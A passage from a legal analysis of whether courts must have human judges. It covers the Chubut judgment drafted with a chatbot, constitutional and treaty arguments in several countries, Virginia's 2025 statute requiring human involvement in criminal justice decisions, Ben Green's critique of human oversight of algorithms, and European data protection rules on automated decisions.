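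The appeal judges relied partly on the right to a "natural judge", meaning a judge whom the law designated before the offence, which Article 18 of Argentina's constitution protects. Judge Carina Estefanía reasoned that this must be a person whom the state has appointed to decide. The provincial constitution also requires judges to give logical and legal grounds for their decisions. Richeri had not disclosed which tool he used or what he had asked it to do, so nobody could tell whether he had used it to tidy up his own text or to work out the answer. The appeal judges also thought he had broken the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), in which the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, forbids judges to delegate decisions to AI. The same rules require judges to check the output and keep personal details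 out of the tool.

The evidence that Richeri had delegated the decision was mixed. The word "re-edited" suggests that a text already existed, and he had announced the guilty verdict in court before he wrote the judgment. Judge Martín Zacchino accepted that a chatbot may properly re-edit a text. But he noticed that the section described the footage being played at the trial, which never happened. The chatbot may have invented that detail, or Richeri may have misremembered.

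The appeal court annulled the judgment and ordered a new trial before a different judge. Prosecutors challenged this, and the highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* (13 March 2026). It held that a court may annul a judgment only if a fault substantially affected constitutional guarantees or caused a party concrete harm. It also held that judges need not list the tools they used, because their deliberation is secret, and that breaking the AI rules does not automatically invalidate a judgment. The court still insisted that judges may not delegate their decisions and that human control must be real, critical and completed before the judgment.

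This ruling forbids delegation but makes it very hard to prove. Estefanía had pointed out that nobody would have discovered the chatbot without the stray line, and a more careful judge would have deleted it. In the highest court's favour, a retrial is a heavy burden on everyone involved, and appeal courts do not usually ask how much of a judgment a clerk drafted. They can still overturn a judgment if its reasons are bad, but a chatbot can write good reasons for a decision no judge has considered, and a court that looks only at the written reasons will not notice.

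The case went back to a new panel of appeal judges, who must rule on the lawyer's original objections. No ruling has been reported. In November 2026 the provincial council that disciplines judges shelved a misconduct complaint against Richeri. The charges listed in Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026) include selling courses online but do not mention the chatbot.

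### A disclosed chatbot in Colombia

Colombia's Constitutional Court had already considered a more open use of a chatbot in its ruling T-323 of August 2024. An autistic boy's mother wanted his health insurer to cover his therapy without charging fees. In January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena ruled in the boy's favour. His judgment included the questions he had put to ChatGPT, one of which was whether autistic children are exempt from such fees, and the chatbot's answers. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot only after reaching his own decision. It also held that AI may not replace a judge in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding, and it told the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines.

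Giammalva Bonfigli notes in *Copiar y pegar* that the Colombian court and the appeal court in Esquel both based their limits on the right to a natural judge. They reached different results largely because the Cartagena judge had disclosed his use of a chatbot. But disclosure does not prove that a judge wrote the legal analysis before asking the chatbot, because the judgment would look the same either way. The Colombian court largely had to trust the judge about the order, as the Wisconsin justices trusted Judge Horne about Loomis's risk score.

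In a criminal case from Cali, the defence found a draft judgment in the court's digital file before the trial had finished. The draft convicted the defendant of sexual offences against a child and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. It showed signs of AI use, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. Colombia's Supreme Court of Justice ruled that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection. AI may have sped up the drafting, but a conviction that a judge wrote without AI before closing arguments would be just as objectionable.

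### What the Polish constitution assumes

These rulings limit how a human judge may use a program, but they do not directly settle whether a legislature could replace the judge with one. Zaradkiewicz, a judge of the Polish Supreme Court, argues in *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial* (2026) that Poland's 1997 constitution rules this out. No provision states that a judge must be human, but Zaradkiewicz bases the argument on assumptions underlying several provisions.

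Article 178 describes judges as people who exercise an office. Office-holders are paid and eventually retire. The German legal scholar Anna Bernzen observes that a program does neither, and somebody can switch it off. Judges also exercise power on behalf of the people, so their appointment must trace back to elected representatives or the head of state. Article 182 allows ordinary citizens to take part in judging, which shows that a judge need not be a lawyer, but these citizens are still human. Article 45 gives everyone the right to a court, which includes the right to be heard by someone who understands the arguments. Zaradkiewicz adds that the parties must also feel understood.

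An argument of this kind shows what the drafters assumed, which may not be what they prohibited. In 1928 Canada's Supreme Court held that women could not sit in the Senate, because the people who wrote "qualified persons" in 1867 had only men in mind. A year later the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, reversed this, holding that "persons" included women. A defender of robot judges could argue that the meaning of "judge" should expand in the same way. Zaradkiewicz can reasonably reply that women could do everything the constitution expected of a senator, while a program cannot hold an office or answer for misconduct in it. But that reply depends on what judges have to do, not on what people in 1997 understood the word to mean.

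The argument from judicial independence rests on fewer assumptions about the word "judge". According to Zaradkiewicz, an independent judge must decide alone, without sharing the decision with anyone outside the court. On this view, a law that obliged judges to follow a program would be unconstitutional. So would a judge's own choice to be bound by it, because independence exists for the sake of the parties and the judge cannot waive it. If Polish courts accepted this argument, it would rule out habitual delegation to a program as well as delegation required by law. Courts would still have to determine whether a judge had treated the program as binding, which the appeal judges in Chubut were unable to do.

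Zaradkiewicz concludes that a robot judge would require a constitutional amendment or at least a new understanding of the existing text. A court can adopt a new understanding without a vote in parliament.

### The German dispute

Article 92 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, entrusts judicial power to "the judges". According to Zaradkiewicz, the prevailing view among German lawyers seems to be that these must be natural persons. The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts took this position in a 2022 paper. One reason is the right to a hearing, which requires a judge to take note of and consider the parties' arguments.

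Lydia Wolff disagrees, arguing in a 2022 book on algorithms as judges that the Basic Law establishes only that a human judge is compatible with it, not that a machine is incompatible. On this reading, introducing what Wolff calls "legal generators" would mean changing many ordinary statutes but not the constitution, and the constitutional concept of a judge could change over time. Wolff answers the point about the off switch by proposing that only the legislature should be able to activate such a system or shut it down, which would give the program a kind of tenure.

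Wolff nonetheless thinks that independent humans must continue to decide complex questions of value in individual cases. An algorithm applies the same value judgments in every case, so whoever designs it gains enormous power over how the law interprets society's values. Whether Walter Dunn deserves twelve or eighteen years for robbing a bank is a complex question of value, so both sides of the dispute would probably leave his sentence to a human judge.

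The two sides differ more over routine work. German law already allows machines to process payment orders, which creditors use to claim debts and debtors can contest before a judge. Zaradkiewicz accepts preliminary decisions by a program if a judge reviews them at a party's request. The same article cites a supposed Estonian plan for a robot judge in disputes worth up to 7,000 euros, but Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing one.

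The 1947 constitution of the German state of Bremen declares that human beings stand higher than technology and machines. That sentence was probably not written with courts in mind, and it is too general to settle whether a judge in Bremen may adopt a program's draft.

### Juries and tenure in the United States

The argument from assumptions is strongest for the American jury. The Sixth Amendment guarantees criminal defendants "an impartial jury of the State and district" where the crime happened, and a program is not a resident of any district. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970) the Supreme Court let states use six jurors instead of twelve. It reasoned that the number twelve was a historical accident and focused instead on the jury's purpose, which it described as placing "the commonsense judgment of a group of laymen" between the accused and the accuser. So even a court that considered only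 the jury's purpose would look for laypeople. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975) the Court added that juries must be drawn from a fair cross-section of the community.

The right to a jury covers the verdict and most facts that raise the maximum sentence, but usually not the choice of sentence. Offences with a maximum of six months in jail generally carry no right to a jury. Defendants who plead guilty, as most do, give up that right.

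Article III of the U.S. Constitution lets federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to reduce their pay while they serve. These protections are meaningless for a program, which cannot misbehave in office or fear a pay cut. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which held that an AI system cannot be an author under the Copyright Act, partly because the act refers to authors' lifespans, heirs and signatures. The Constitution sets minimum ages for the President and members of Congress but no qualifications for judges. This omission only weakly supports allowing an AI judge, because judges must also swear to support the Constitution.

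Article III does not apply to state judges, who sentence most American prisoners and usually serve fixed terms or face elections. To challenge sentencing by an AI, a defendant in a state court would have to rely on the state's constitution or on due process. Due process requires a neutral judge, but no court has had to decide whether that excludes a machine.

Even in federal court, tenure does not guarantee that judges hear the witnesses or write the findings themselves. In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a magistrate judge heard conflicting testimony about a defendant's statements to federal agents and recommended believing the agents. The district judge accepted the recommendation from the written record without hearing the witnesses. The Supreme Court allowed this because the final decision remained with the district judge. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Court criticised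 judges who copy findings drafted by the winning side's lawyers, but it held that the findings still count as the judge's own. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), it refused to let lawyers question a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, reasoning that judges cannot be questioned that way either.

Together, these rulings resemble the position of Chubut's highest court. The US Constitution very probably requires a human judge to issue Dunn's sentence, but it gives Dunn few ways to find out whether that judge considered the sentence.

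### What the fair-trial treaties add

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, uses almost the same words and adds that the tribunal must be competent. Neither article explicitly requires a human judge. In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, Farooqui argues that both imply one, since the Convention dates from 1950, when a machine judge was science fiction. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet had a case about a machine judge.

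One judgment of the European Court does offer some support for requiring human judges. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the justice minister had put four people on a new appeal court in place of candidates whom an expert committee had ranked higher. The European Court held that a panel including one of the four was not a tribunal established by law. It said a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. A program might be technically competent, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that it had moral integrity. However, the European Court calls the Convention a living instrument and reads it in the light of present conditions, so its interpretation could change if people came to accept machine judges.

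Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN expert on judicial independence, reached a firmer conclusion in her 2025 report. In the passage Farooqui quotes, she writes that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human ...". Her reports carry weight but do not bind governments. The word "access" also leaves room for disagreement, because a defendant sentenced by a program still has some access to a human judge if he can appeal to one.

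Farooqui's own proposal has a similar gap. It would guarantee that human judicial officers make or "superintend" every final decision, but a judge who supervises a program that issues hundreds of detention orders a day is arguably superintending them. In 2021, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, took the stricter position that a judge should not delegate even part of a decision to AI. Taken literally, that might rule out some risk scores.

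Treaties also vary in force. The United States has ratified the Covenant but declared that its main provisions do not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so Dunn could not rely on Article 14 there. Article 6 of the Covenant allows executions only after a final judgment by a competent court. If "court" means a human court, a state that executed someone on a program's verdict would violate the treaty.

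### Consent to a machine's decision

Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, takes a position between these. Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, gave this lecture in Sydney in August 2026. He encourages lawyers and judges to use AI, and expects machines to make judicial decisions in some fields and places. But he thinks an AI can probably never be an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6, though he notes that others disagree. He also finds it hard to imagine a machine as a "jury", which Australia's constitution requires for serious federal offences.

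Vos calls the right to a human decision "deeply entrenched" in the constitutional settlement, but also says that changing it would take legislation. In Britain, Parliament can pass that legislation by an ordinary majority, so a government with enough votes could change the right, though judges and ministers acting alone could not.

Vos's main exception is for people who give free and fully informed consent. The examples are disputes about money. eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, nine in ten without a human. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes, although a human arbitrator reviews its draft. Vos expects that many people will prefer an answer in minutes to waiting months or years for a judge, and he sees no reason in principle to stop competent businesses from agreeing to this.

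Consent is much less free in jail. If the court offered Dunn a bail decision from a program tonight or a hearing before a judge in three days, he might choose the program only to shorten the wait. American criminal law tolerates a lot of this pressure. Since *Brady v. United States* (1970), a guilty plea can be valid even if the defendant entered it to avoid the death penalty. A consent exception modelled on plea bargaining could therefore move most cases to machines without anyone repealing the right to a human judge.

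Whether Dunn should be able to consent depends on whom the requirement for a human judge is meant to protect. If it is meant to show respect for Dunn, he can reasonably waive it, as Susienka accepts. If it is meant to keep officials in place who can refuse an unjust order, it also protects other people, and he cannot waive it for them. European human rights law partly recognises this distinction, since a waiver of fair-trial rights must not conflict with an important public interest.

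### Assisted decisions and machine-made ones

Vos finds it hardest to separate decisions a machine makes from those it only assists. The research tools that lawyers and judges now use can also answer the question the case raises, much faster than a judge can check the answer. Vos says that if a judge receives 1,000 recommendations, economic and time pressure will inevitably lead to approval. Reviewing them would take fifty hours even at three minutes each, the Utah judges' median for search warrants.

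Courts already use AI at that scale. In the first half of 2026, administrative courts in Río Negro, the Argentine province north of Chubut, produced 3,461 of their 4,373 rulings with AI assistance, according to BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026). Judges there remain responsible for every decision. The figure does not show how many rulings they seriously considered, since "assistance" could mean anything from correcting spelling to drafting the whole text. These are also not criminal cases.

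Some courts have responded with rules for their own judges. The Philippine Supreme Court's 2026 framework treats AI as an aid and leaves decisions to human judges. In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for the state's lower courts in July 2025, and more Indian court rules followed in 2026. Kerala's policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide on an order or judgment. It also requires courts to record each use of an AI tool, including how a human checked the output.

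With a record of that kind, the appeal judges in Esquel could have answered most of the questions they left unanswered. Court rules are also quick to write and easy to correct when the technology changes. But the same court can relax them under pressure from a backlog, and Chubut's rules did not give the defendant a new trial. The rules work best for collecting evidence about what judges did, provided that a defendant can see the record and a court will act on it. A statute or constitution would have to set the consequences. European legislation has begun to regulate the use of AI in courts, and some countries are considering constitutional amendments.

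### Arrests fall outside most of these guarantees

Almost all of these guarantees concern the person who decides a case in court. Police officers have no constitutional tenure and are not a tribunal, and the right to a natural judge does not apply to them. The European Convention allows arrest on reasonable suspicion of an offence, which is a standard of evidence, but it does not specify who or what must hold the suspicion.

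Constitutions and treaties mostly provide for a judge soon after the arrest. The European Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both require the authorities to bring a person arrested on a criminal charge "promptly" before a judge or a similar officer. In *Schiesser v. Switzerland* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that this officer must personally hear the detainee. Poland's constitution requires the police to hand a detainee over to a court within 48 hours, and the detainee must be released unless the court orders detention within the next 24 hours. Under Germany's Basic Law, the police may not hold anyone on their own authority beyond the end of the day after the arrest. If "judge" means a human, these rules require a human to consider the detention within a few days.

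Some constitutions also limit who can order an arrest. Article 18 of Argentina's constitution, which guarantees a natural judge, forbids arrest without a written order from a "competent authority". That phrase is even vaguer than "judge", so a legislature might try to give the authority to a program. In the United States, the *Shadwick* ruling on court clerks leaves room for a similar attempt, and many arrests need no warrant.

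So an immigration officer who must arrest anyone a phone app identifies as deportable could comply with most of these provisions. The detainee might get a human judge later, but by then the officers have used force. Someone held for an hour because of a wrong match and then released never comes before a judge.

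## Virginia's 2025 statute on criminal justice decisions

Since 1 July 2025, an ordinary Virginia statute has expressly required a human decision-maker for most criminal justice decisions, though not for arrests. The legislature weakened the statute's wording at the last stage, and a judge who hardly looks at a case can probably still comply.

### The decisions on the list

Section 19.2-11.14, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), applies to all decisions "related to" the following:

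- pretrial detention or release
- prosecution
- adjudication, which includes the verdict
- sentencing
- probation and parole
- correctional supervision
- rehabilitation

The judge or other person charged with such a decision must make it, and "no such decision shall be made without the involvement of a human decision-maker". Anyone affected may bring "any challenge or objection permitted by law" to the use of an AI tool's recommendation or prediction.

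The rules on who decides and on human involvement do not mention AI, so a court can apply them without deciding whether a particular program counts as AI. The definition of an AI tool matters only for the right to challenge. It covers any algorithm that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, so it probably includes the simple points system that Virginia judges use at sentencing but not a program that only summarises the evidence.

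The list is so broad that the same rule applies to a life sentence and to a prisoner's place in a training course, but it does not include arrest. A lawyer could argue that issuing an arrest warrant is "related to" prosecution, though that argument would not help someone whom an officer arrests in the street without a warrant.

A separate Virginia act from 2022 kept facial recognition matches out of warrant affidavits. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists it among the laws expiring in 2026. A stricter rule replaced it for campus police on 1 July 2026. They may not buy or deploy the technology unless a statute expressly authorises it, under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*. A 2026 bill on police policies for using AI systems failed, according to VPAP's *Virginia General Assembly Bills and Issues*.

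### How the wording changed

Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat from Chesapeake, introduced the bill. Two committees and the governor then rewrote it.

| Version | Date in 2025 | Who proposed it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As introduced | 3 January | Hayes | A qualified human reviews and approves a tool's output before anyone uses it, and records the reasons |
| House version | 17 January | House Committee for Courts of Justice | The output may not be the sole basis for a decision, and a human makes the final decision |
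| Senate version, which both houses passed | 12 February | Senate Committee for Courts of Justice | The official charged with the decision makes it, and not solely on the basis of the output |
| As enacted | 24 March | Governor Glenn Youngkin | The official charged with the decision makes it, and a human decision-maker is involved |

Hayes's original text, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), required a record of the program's recommendation and of the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. The House committee's version dropped that requirement and, perhaps by accident, left sentencing off the list. The Senate committee's version put sentencing back and added the right to challenge. Both houses passed this text in February. The copy they sent to the governor, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend the Code of Virginia* (2025), still contained the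 sole-basis rule.

Youngkin, a Republican, replaced the ban on sole reliance with the sentence on human involvement. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025) calls this "clarifying language regarding a human decision-maker" and does not mention the ban's removal. It also says that the governor removed the right to challenge, but the final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 637* (2025), keeps that right for recommendations and predictions and drops it only for the use of the tool itself.

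On 2 April legislators had the governor's changes to 160 bills to consider. They accepted the changes to this bill by 96 votes to none in the House and 40 to none in the Senate, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence-based tool; definition, use of tool* (2025). The summary on that page misstates the law because it still describes the sole-basis rule.

It is unclear who, if anyone, asked Youngkin to drop the rule. The National Court Reporters Association had approached the governor's office about the bill, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes*. But in her letter, the association's president, Lemons (2025), warns against AI in the justice system without proposing any wording. The letter is also dated the day the governor's changes reached the House, so it is very unlikely to have influenced them.

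Hayes's statements fit both versions of the bill. While the sole-basis rule was still in it, Hayes told a radio reporter that the bill "just simply" barred decisions made with AI "without human intervention" (Pope, 2025, *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?*), and the enacted text does bar them. Hayes later described the aim as "preventing over-reliance" on AI tools (Pope, *State legislators wrestled with AI this session*), and the deleted sole-basis rule mattered more for that aim.

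### A sentence approved in thirty seconds

Suppose Walter Dunn has pleaded guilty to robbery in a Virginia court, and a program recommends nine years in prison. The judge reads only the recommendation, agrees within thirty seconds and signs the order.

Under Hayes's original text, the judge has broken the law by not recording any reasons, though one sentence, such as "the recommendation reflects the seriousness of the offence", might be enough to comply. The bill required a review but set no standard for it, so a thirty-second review could qualify. It even let a judge rely solely on a recommendation as long as there was a record of the oversight.

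Under the sole-basis rule, the judge has broken the law because nothing else supports the nine years. This would be difficult to prove, because the judge heard the facts when Dunn pleaded guilty and can say that they also influenced the decision.

The judge has probably not violated the enacted text. Virginia law charges the judge with sentencing, the judge signed the order, and a human was involved. Dunn's lawyer could argue that someone who copies a number has not "made" a decision. A court might agree, but it would have to invent a test, because the section does not require the judge to read the file or think about the case.

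### "Made by" and "involvement"

The requirement of human involvement matters when the person charged with a decision is not a judge. In Virginia's code, the word "person" normally includes companies. Suppose the state put a company in charge of supervising people on probation, and the company's program decided by itself who had broken the conditions. Without this requirement, the company could say that it had made the decision. The section now requires a human decision-maker in that case also.

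The extra sentence may weaken the statute's requirement for judges. Courts usually presume that every sentence in a statute has a purpose. If "made by" already meant that a judge must weigh the case, there would be little need to add that a human must be involved, so lawyers for the state could argue that "made by" only identifies who has the authority to sign. Dunn could reply that the section requires a human *decision-maker*, so the human has to decide something and not merely be present.

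The drafting history supports both sides. The legislature removed an explicit ban on sole reliance, which suggests sole reliance is now allowed. But its staff had described the change as a clarification, and members may have thought they were keeping the ban.

### What Dunn could do about it

The section sets no penalty and does not specify what happens to a sentence imposed in breach of it. It preserves the right to bring any challenge "permitted by law", which gives Dunn no grounds he did not already have. He would also have to object at the hearing, because Virginia's appeal courts generally refuse to consider points that a lawyer did not raise at the time. He can object only if he knows about the program, and the section does not require anyone to tell him. He could have learned about it from the written record that Hayes's original bill provided for.

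An appeal would be hard to win even then. Virginia's Court of Appeals does not review whether a sentence within the statutory range is proportionate, according to a case summary on law.co. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Administrative* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court rejected a complaint about a victim impact statement, saying it could not substitute its judgment for the trial court's. The trial judge had reviewed the statement and excluded the irrelevant parts. A judge who spent thirty seconds on a recommendation would have a weaker claim to such deference.

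Dunn could still argue that the legislature meant courts to enforce section 19.2-11.14, if necessary by ordering a new sentencing, because the statute on Virginia's sentencing guidelines expressly bars appeals over a judge's failure to follow its procedures and section 19.2-11.14 has no such bar. No court is publicly known to have applied the section.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

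Dunn's case illustrates a general criticism of such laws. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that humans keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Virginia moved from a rule like those restricting solely automated decisions to one closer to those stressing human discretion.

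Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that none of these rules can be relied on, because people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explanations of a program's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. When people depart from a program's advice, they often do so in the wrong cases. They fail partly because overseeing a program is harder than making the prediction themselves. An agency buys a program because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

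The law may then do harm by making a flawed program look safe. Suppose the program in Dunn's case recommends sentences that are too long for people from poor neighbourhoods. When critics ask why the court bought it, officials can answer that a human judge makes every decision. If the nine-year sentence later proves indefensible, they can blame the judge. Something like this happened in Detroit after the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people who used it. The police chief, who had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "a horrible investigation".

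Green also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling. The Wisconsin justices thought risk scores could improve sentencing, which would require the scores to change some sentences, but they upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had made no difference to it.

The claim that people override programs badly usually depends on how well people predict. It is less convincing for sentencing than for bail because sentencing judges also weigh blame. The arguments from respect and refusal do not depend on catching errors either, but a judge who signs after thirty seconds has not shown Dunn much respect or seriously considered refusing. Green's point about false reassurance therefore applies to these arguments too.

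Green would keep human oversight, but before adopting a program, an agency would have to justify in writing that it suits the decision and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval for surveillance technology. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion, such as sentencing, to humans alone unless the program was trustworthy and tests showed that it improved human decisions. Virginia's section requires no test or approval before a court starts using a program.

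### Experiments and better-designed oversight

Recent evidence supports Green on over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

Annotation has much lower stakes than sentencing, and a judge may take more care, but the result about effort still matters for how legislators write these rules. Virginia judges must explain in writing why they depart from the sentencing guidelines, but not why they follow them. A similar rule for a program's recommendations would make agreement the easier choice, like the duty reported in China. Hayes's original bill avoided this by requiring reasons for either accepting or rejecting a recommendation.

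A program that is usually right also gives its overseer few reasons to look closely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that the system was usually but not always correct. It concludes that giving people in this position meaningful help is not easy.

The evidence from simulated court decisions is more mixed. Green and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without a risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the score did not make decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. Green, however, writes of this line of research that advice from an algorithm can improve people's predictions, though people usually misjudge when to depart from it.

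Other researchers accept much of this evidence and try to improve the overseer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops, looks at the overseer's screen and at how the work is organised. One choice is whether to employ subject experts or people trained to spot AI failures. Another approach is to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Green agrees that having them make a preliminary decision before they see the program's output can help.

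In Dunn's case, the judge would have to enter a provisional sentence before seeing the program's figure of nine years. A careless judge could still type the first number that comes to mind, but could no longer just copy the program's. The computer's log would also show whether the judge changed the sentence after seeing the program's figure, whereas in *Loomis* the justices had to rely on Judge Horne's own statement about whether the program had affected the sentence.

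Such measures focus on the official. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that it is just as important for the person being judged to be able to understand, question and reshape the decision. For Dunn, that would mean seeing the recommendation long enough before the hearing to prepare a response.

Green doubts that better-designed oversight can answer the whole objection. If judges became very good at catching a program's mistakes, it would be harder to argue that the court should never have bought it, even if its use was unjust for other reasons. That is a good reason to decide whether a program belongs in a courtroom before designing its oversight. But where a court already uses one, a provisional sentence and early disclosure would protect Dunn better than a statute that requires only that a human be involved.

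## European law from the French ban of 1978 to Italy's 2025 act

Virginia's statute requires little more than a human's involvement. European lawmakers have set different limits, beginning with France in 1978. French law forbids judges to base certain decisions on automated personality profiles. The Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 EU law on personal data held by police, prosecutors and criminal courts, restricts solely automated decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for many others. Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves the judgment itself to the magistrate, a term that in Italy covers prosecutors as well as judges.

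| Law | Decisions covered | What it forbids | Exceptions | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 law | Court decisions that assess a person's behaviour | Basing them on automated evaluation of personality | None | Appeal courts |
| Law Enforcement Directive, article 11 | Decisions with an adverse legal effect or another significant effect, including arrests | Making them solely by automated means | A law may allow them with safeguards | Courts; data protection authorities, except over judges' work |
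| AI Act | Crime predictions; police action after biometric identification | Predictions based only on profiling or personality; adverse decisions based only on live identification | Tools that support a human assessment already based on facts about a crime | National supervisors |
| Italy, Law 132/2025, article 15 | Decisions of judges and prosecutors | Leaving the law, the evidence or the measure to AI | None, though AI may do auxiliary work | Appeal courts; the justice ministry authorises tools |

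### France and the personality profile

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan to link files on French citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978, which set the first French standards for public algorithms, according to Lanna's *France* (2026).

The final text, Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), prohibits using automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality as a basis ("fondement") for any court decision that involves assessing human behaviour. For administrative and private decisions of the same kind, it prohibits such processing only as the sole basis ("seul fondement"). Officials and companies could therefore use it alongside other grounds, although Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Automating Society 2019*, describes the law as an unconditional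 ban on automated decisions.

The contrast suggests that a French judge could not rely on a profile even alongside other reasons. In *Loomis*, Judge Horne cited the risk assessment as one of three reasons for refusing probation, which would have been hard to defend in France. A judge who read a profile but gave it no weight would probably have complied with the law.

Parliament rewrote the rule in 2018, when it adapted French law to new EU legislation. The Senate wanted to forbid court decisions based on profiling. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL104*, objected that this would protect people less than a ban on court decisions based on automated processing of personal data. The National Assembly's law committee adopted Forteza's wording, which the present law follows closely. Under that law, a court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may not be based on automated processing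 of personal data "intended to evaluate" aspects of that person's personality.

Forteza's version is still narrower than the explanation implies, because it covers only processing meant to evaluate personality. It would cover COMPAS, the program in Loomis's case, but not a face match, and probably not a program that calculates a sentence from the weight of the drugs. The original rule applied to processing that gave a definition of someone's personality, while the present one depends on the purpose of the processing. A judge might ask a general chatbot to summarise a file and receive a paragraph calling the defendant impulsive and remorseless. Whether that breaks the law depends on whether a court considers the tool's purpose or how the judge used it.

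AFCDP's *Protection des données personnelles Tome 3*, an annotated edition of the law, shows that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has no power to supervise how courts process data when they judge cases. This protects judges from an administrative agency, but it leaves no outside body to check which tools they use. A defendant who objects to a tool has to raise the objection on appeal.

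### A ban that legislation can lift

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers more decisions than the French court rule, including arrests. It prohibits any decision based solely on automated processing that has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. "Solely" means no human had a meaningful part in the decision, as Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) explains for the same word in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

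The prohibition does not apply if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. Under article 11 of the directive, a parliament could therefore authorise a program to issue detention orders, provided that detainees could obtain human intervention, even if only after they had been locked up. Article 6 of the European Convention and national constitutions might still prevent this.

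French law has no such exception, though a later statute could create one. Besides the rule on court decisions, it forbids any other decision with legal or significant effects that rests only on automated processing meant to predict or evaluate personal aspects of someone. The French wording may be narrower than the directive's, because a face-matching program identifies a person without obviously evaluating anything about them. FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec (2026), in *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report*, nonetheless consider the provision a faithful version of article 11.

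Their main complaint is about enforcement. Both are connected with La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that has brought many of the French cases, so they write as critics. The group asked the CNIL for its documents on predictive policing software. The CNIL answered that it had never received or produced any, apart from scattered references in reports, although thousands of municipal police officers use such systems. But in October 2024 it reprimanded two ministries over a criminal records database with more than 24 million files, partly because they had not taken every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data. It gave them until 31 October 2026 to comply, but could not fine them because French law exempts the state from such fines.

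Police have disregarded French data law before. Kayser-Bril cites a 2011 parliamentary review which found that more than a quarter of police databases had no legal authorisation. The government later legalised them.

In *Comdribus* (March 2026), a case about French law, the EU Court of Justice ruled that police may not systematically take biometric data, such as fingerprints and photographs, from everyone they reasonably suspect of an offence. They must decide in each case whether taking the data is strictly necessary and give reasons. The ruling concerns the directive's protection for sensitive data, not article 11, which does not require an individual judgment with stated reasons.

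### When the score is the decision

A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid if the program only produces a score and a human signs off afterwards. Lawyers had long disagreed about which step in multi-step profiling counts as the decision, and De Cooman identifies this as one of four controversies. The Court of Justice addressed the question in December 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v. Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case.

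SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it did not have the formula. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, since otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company.

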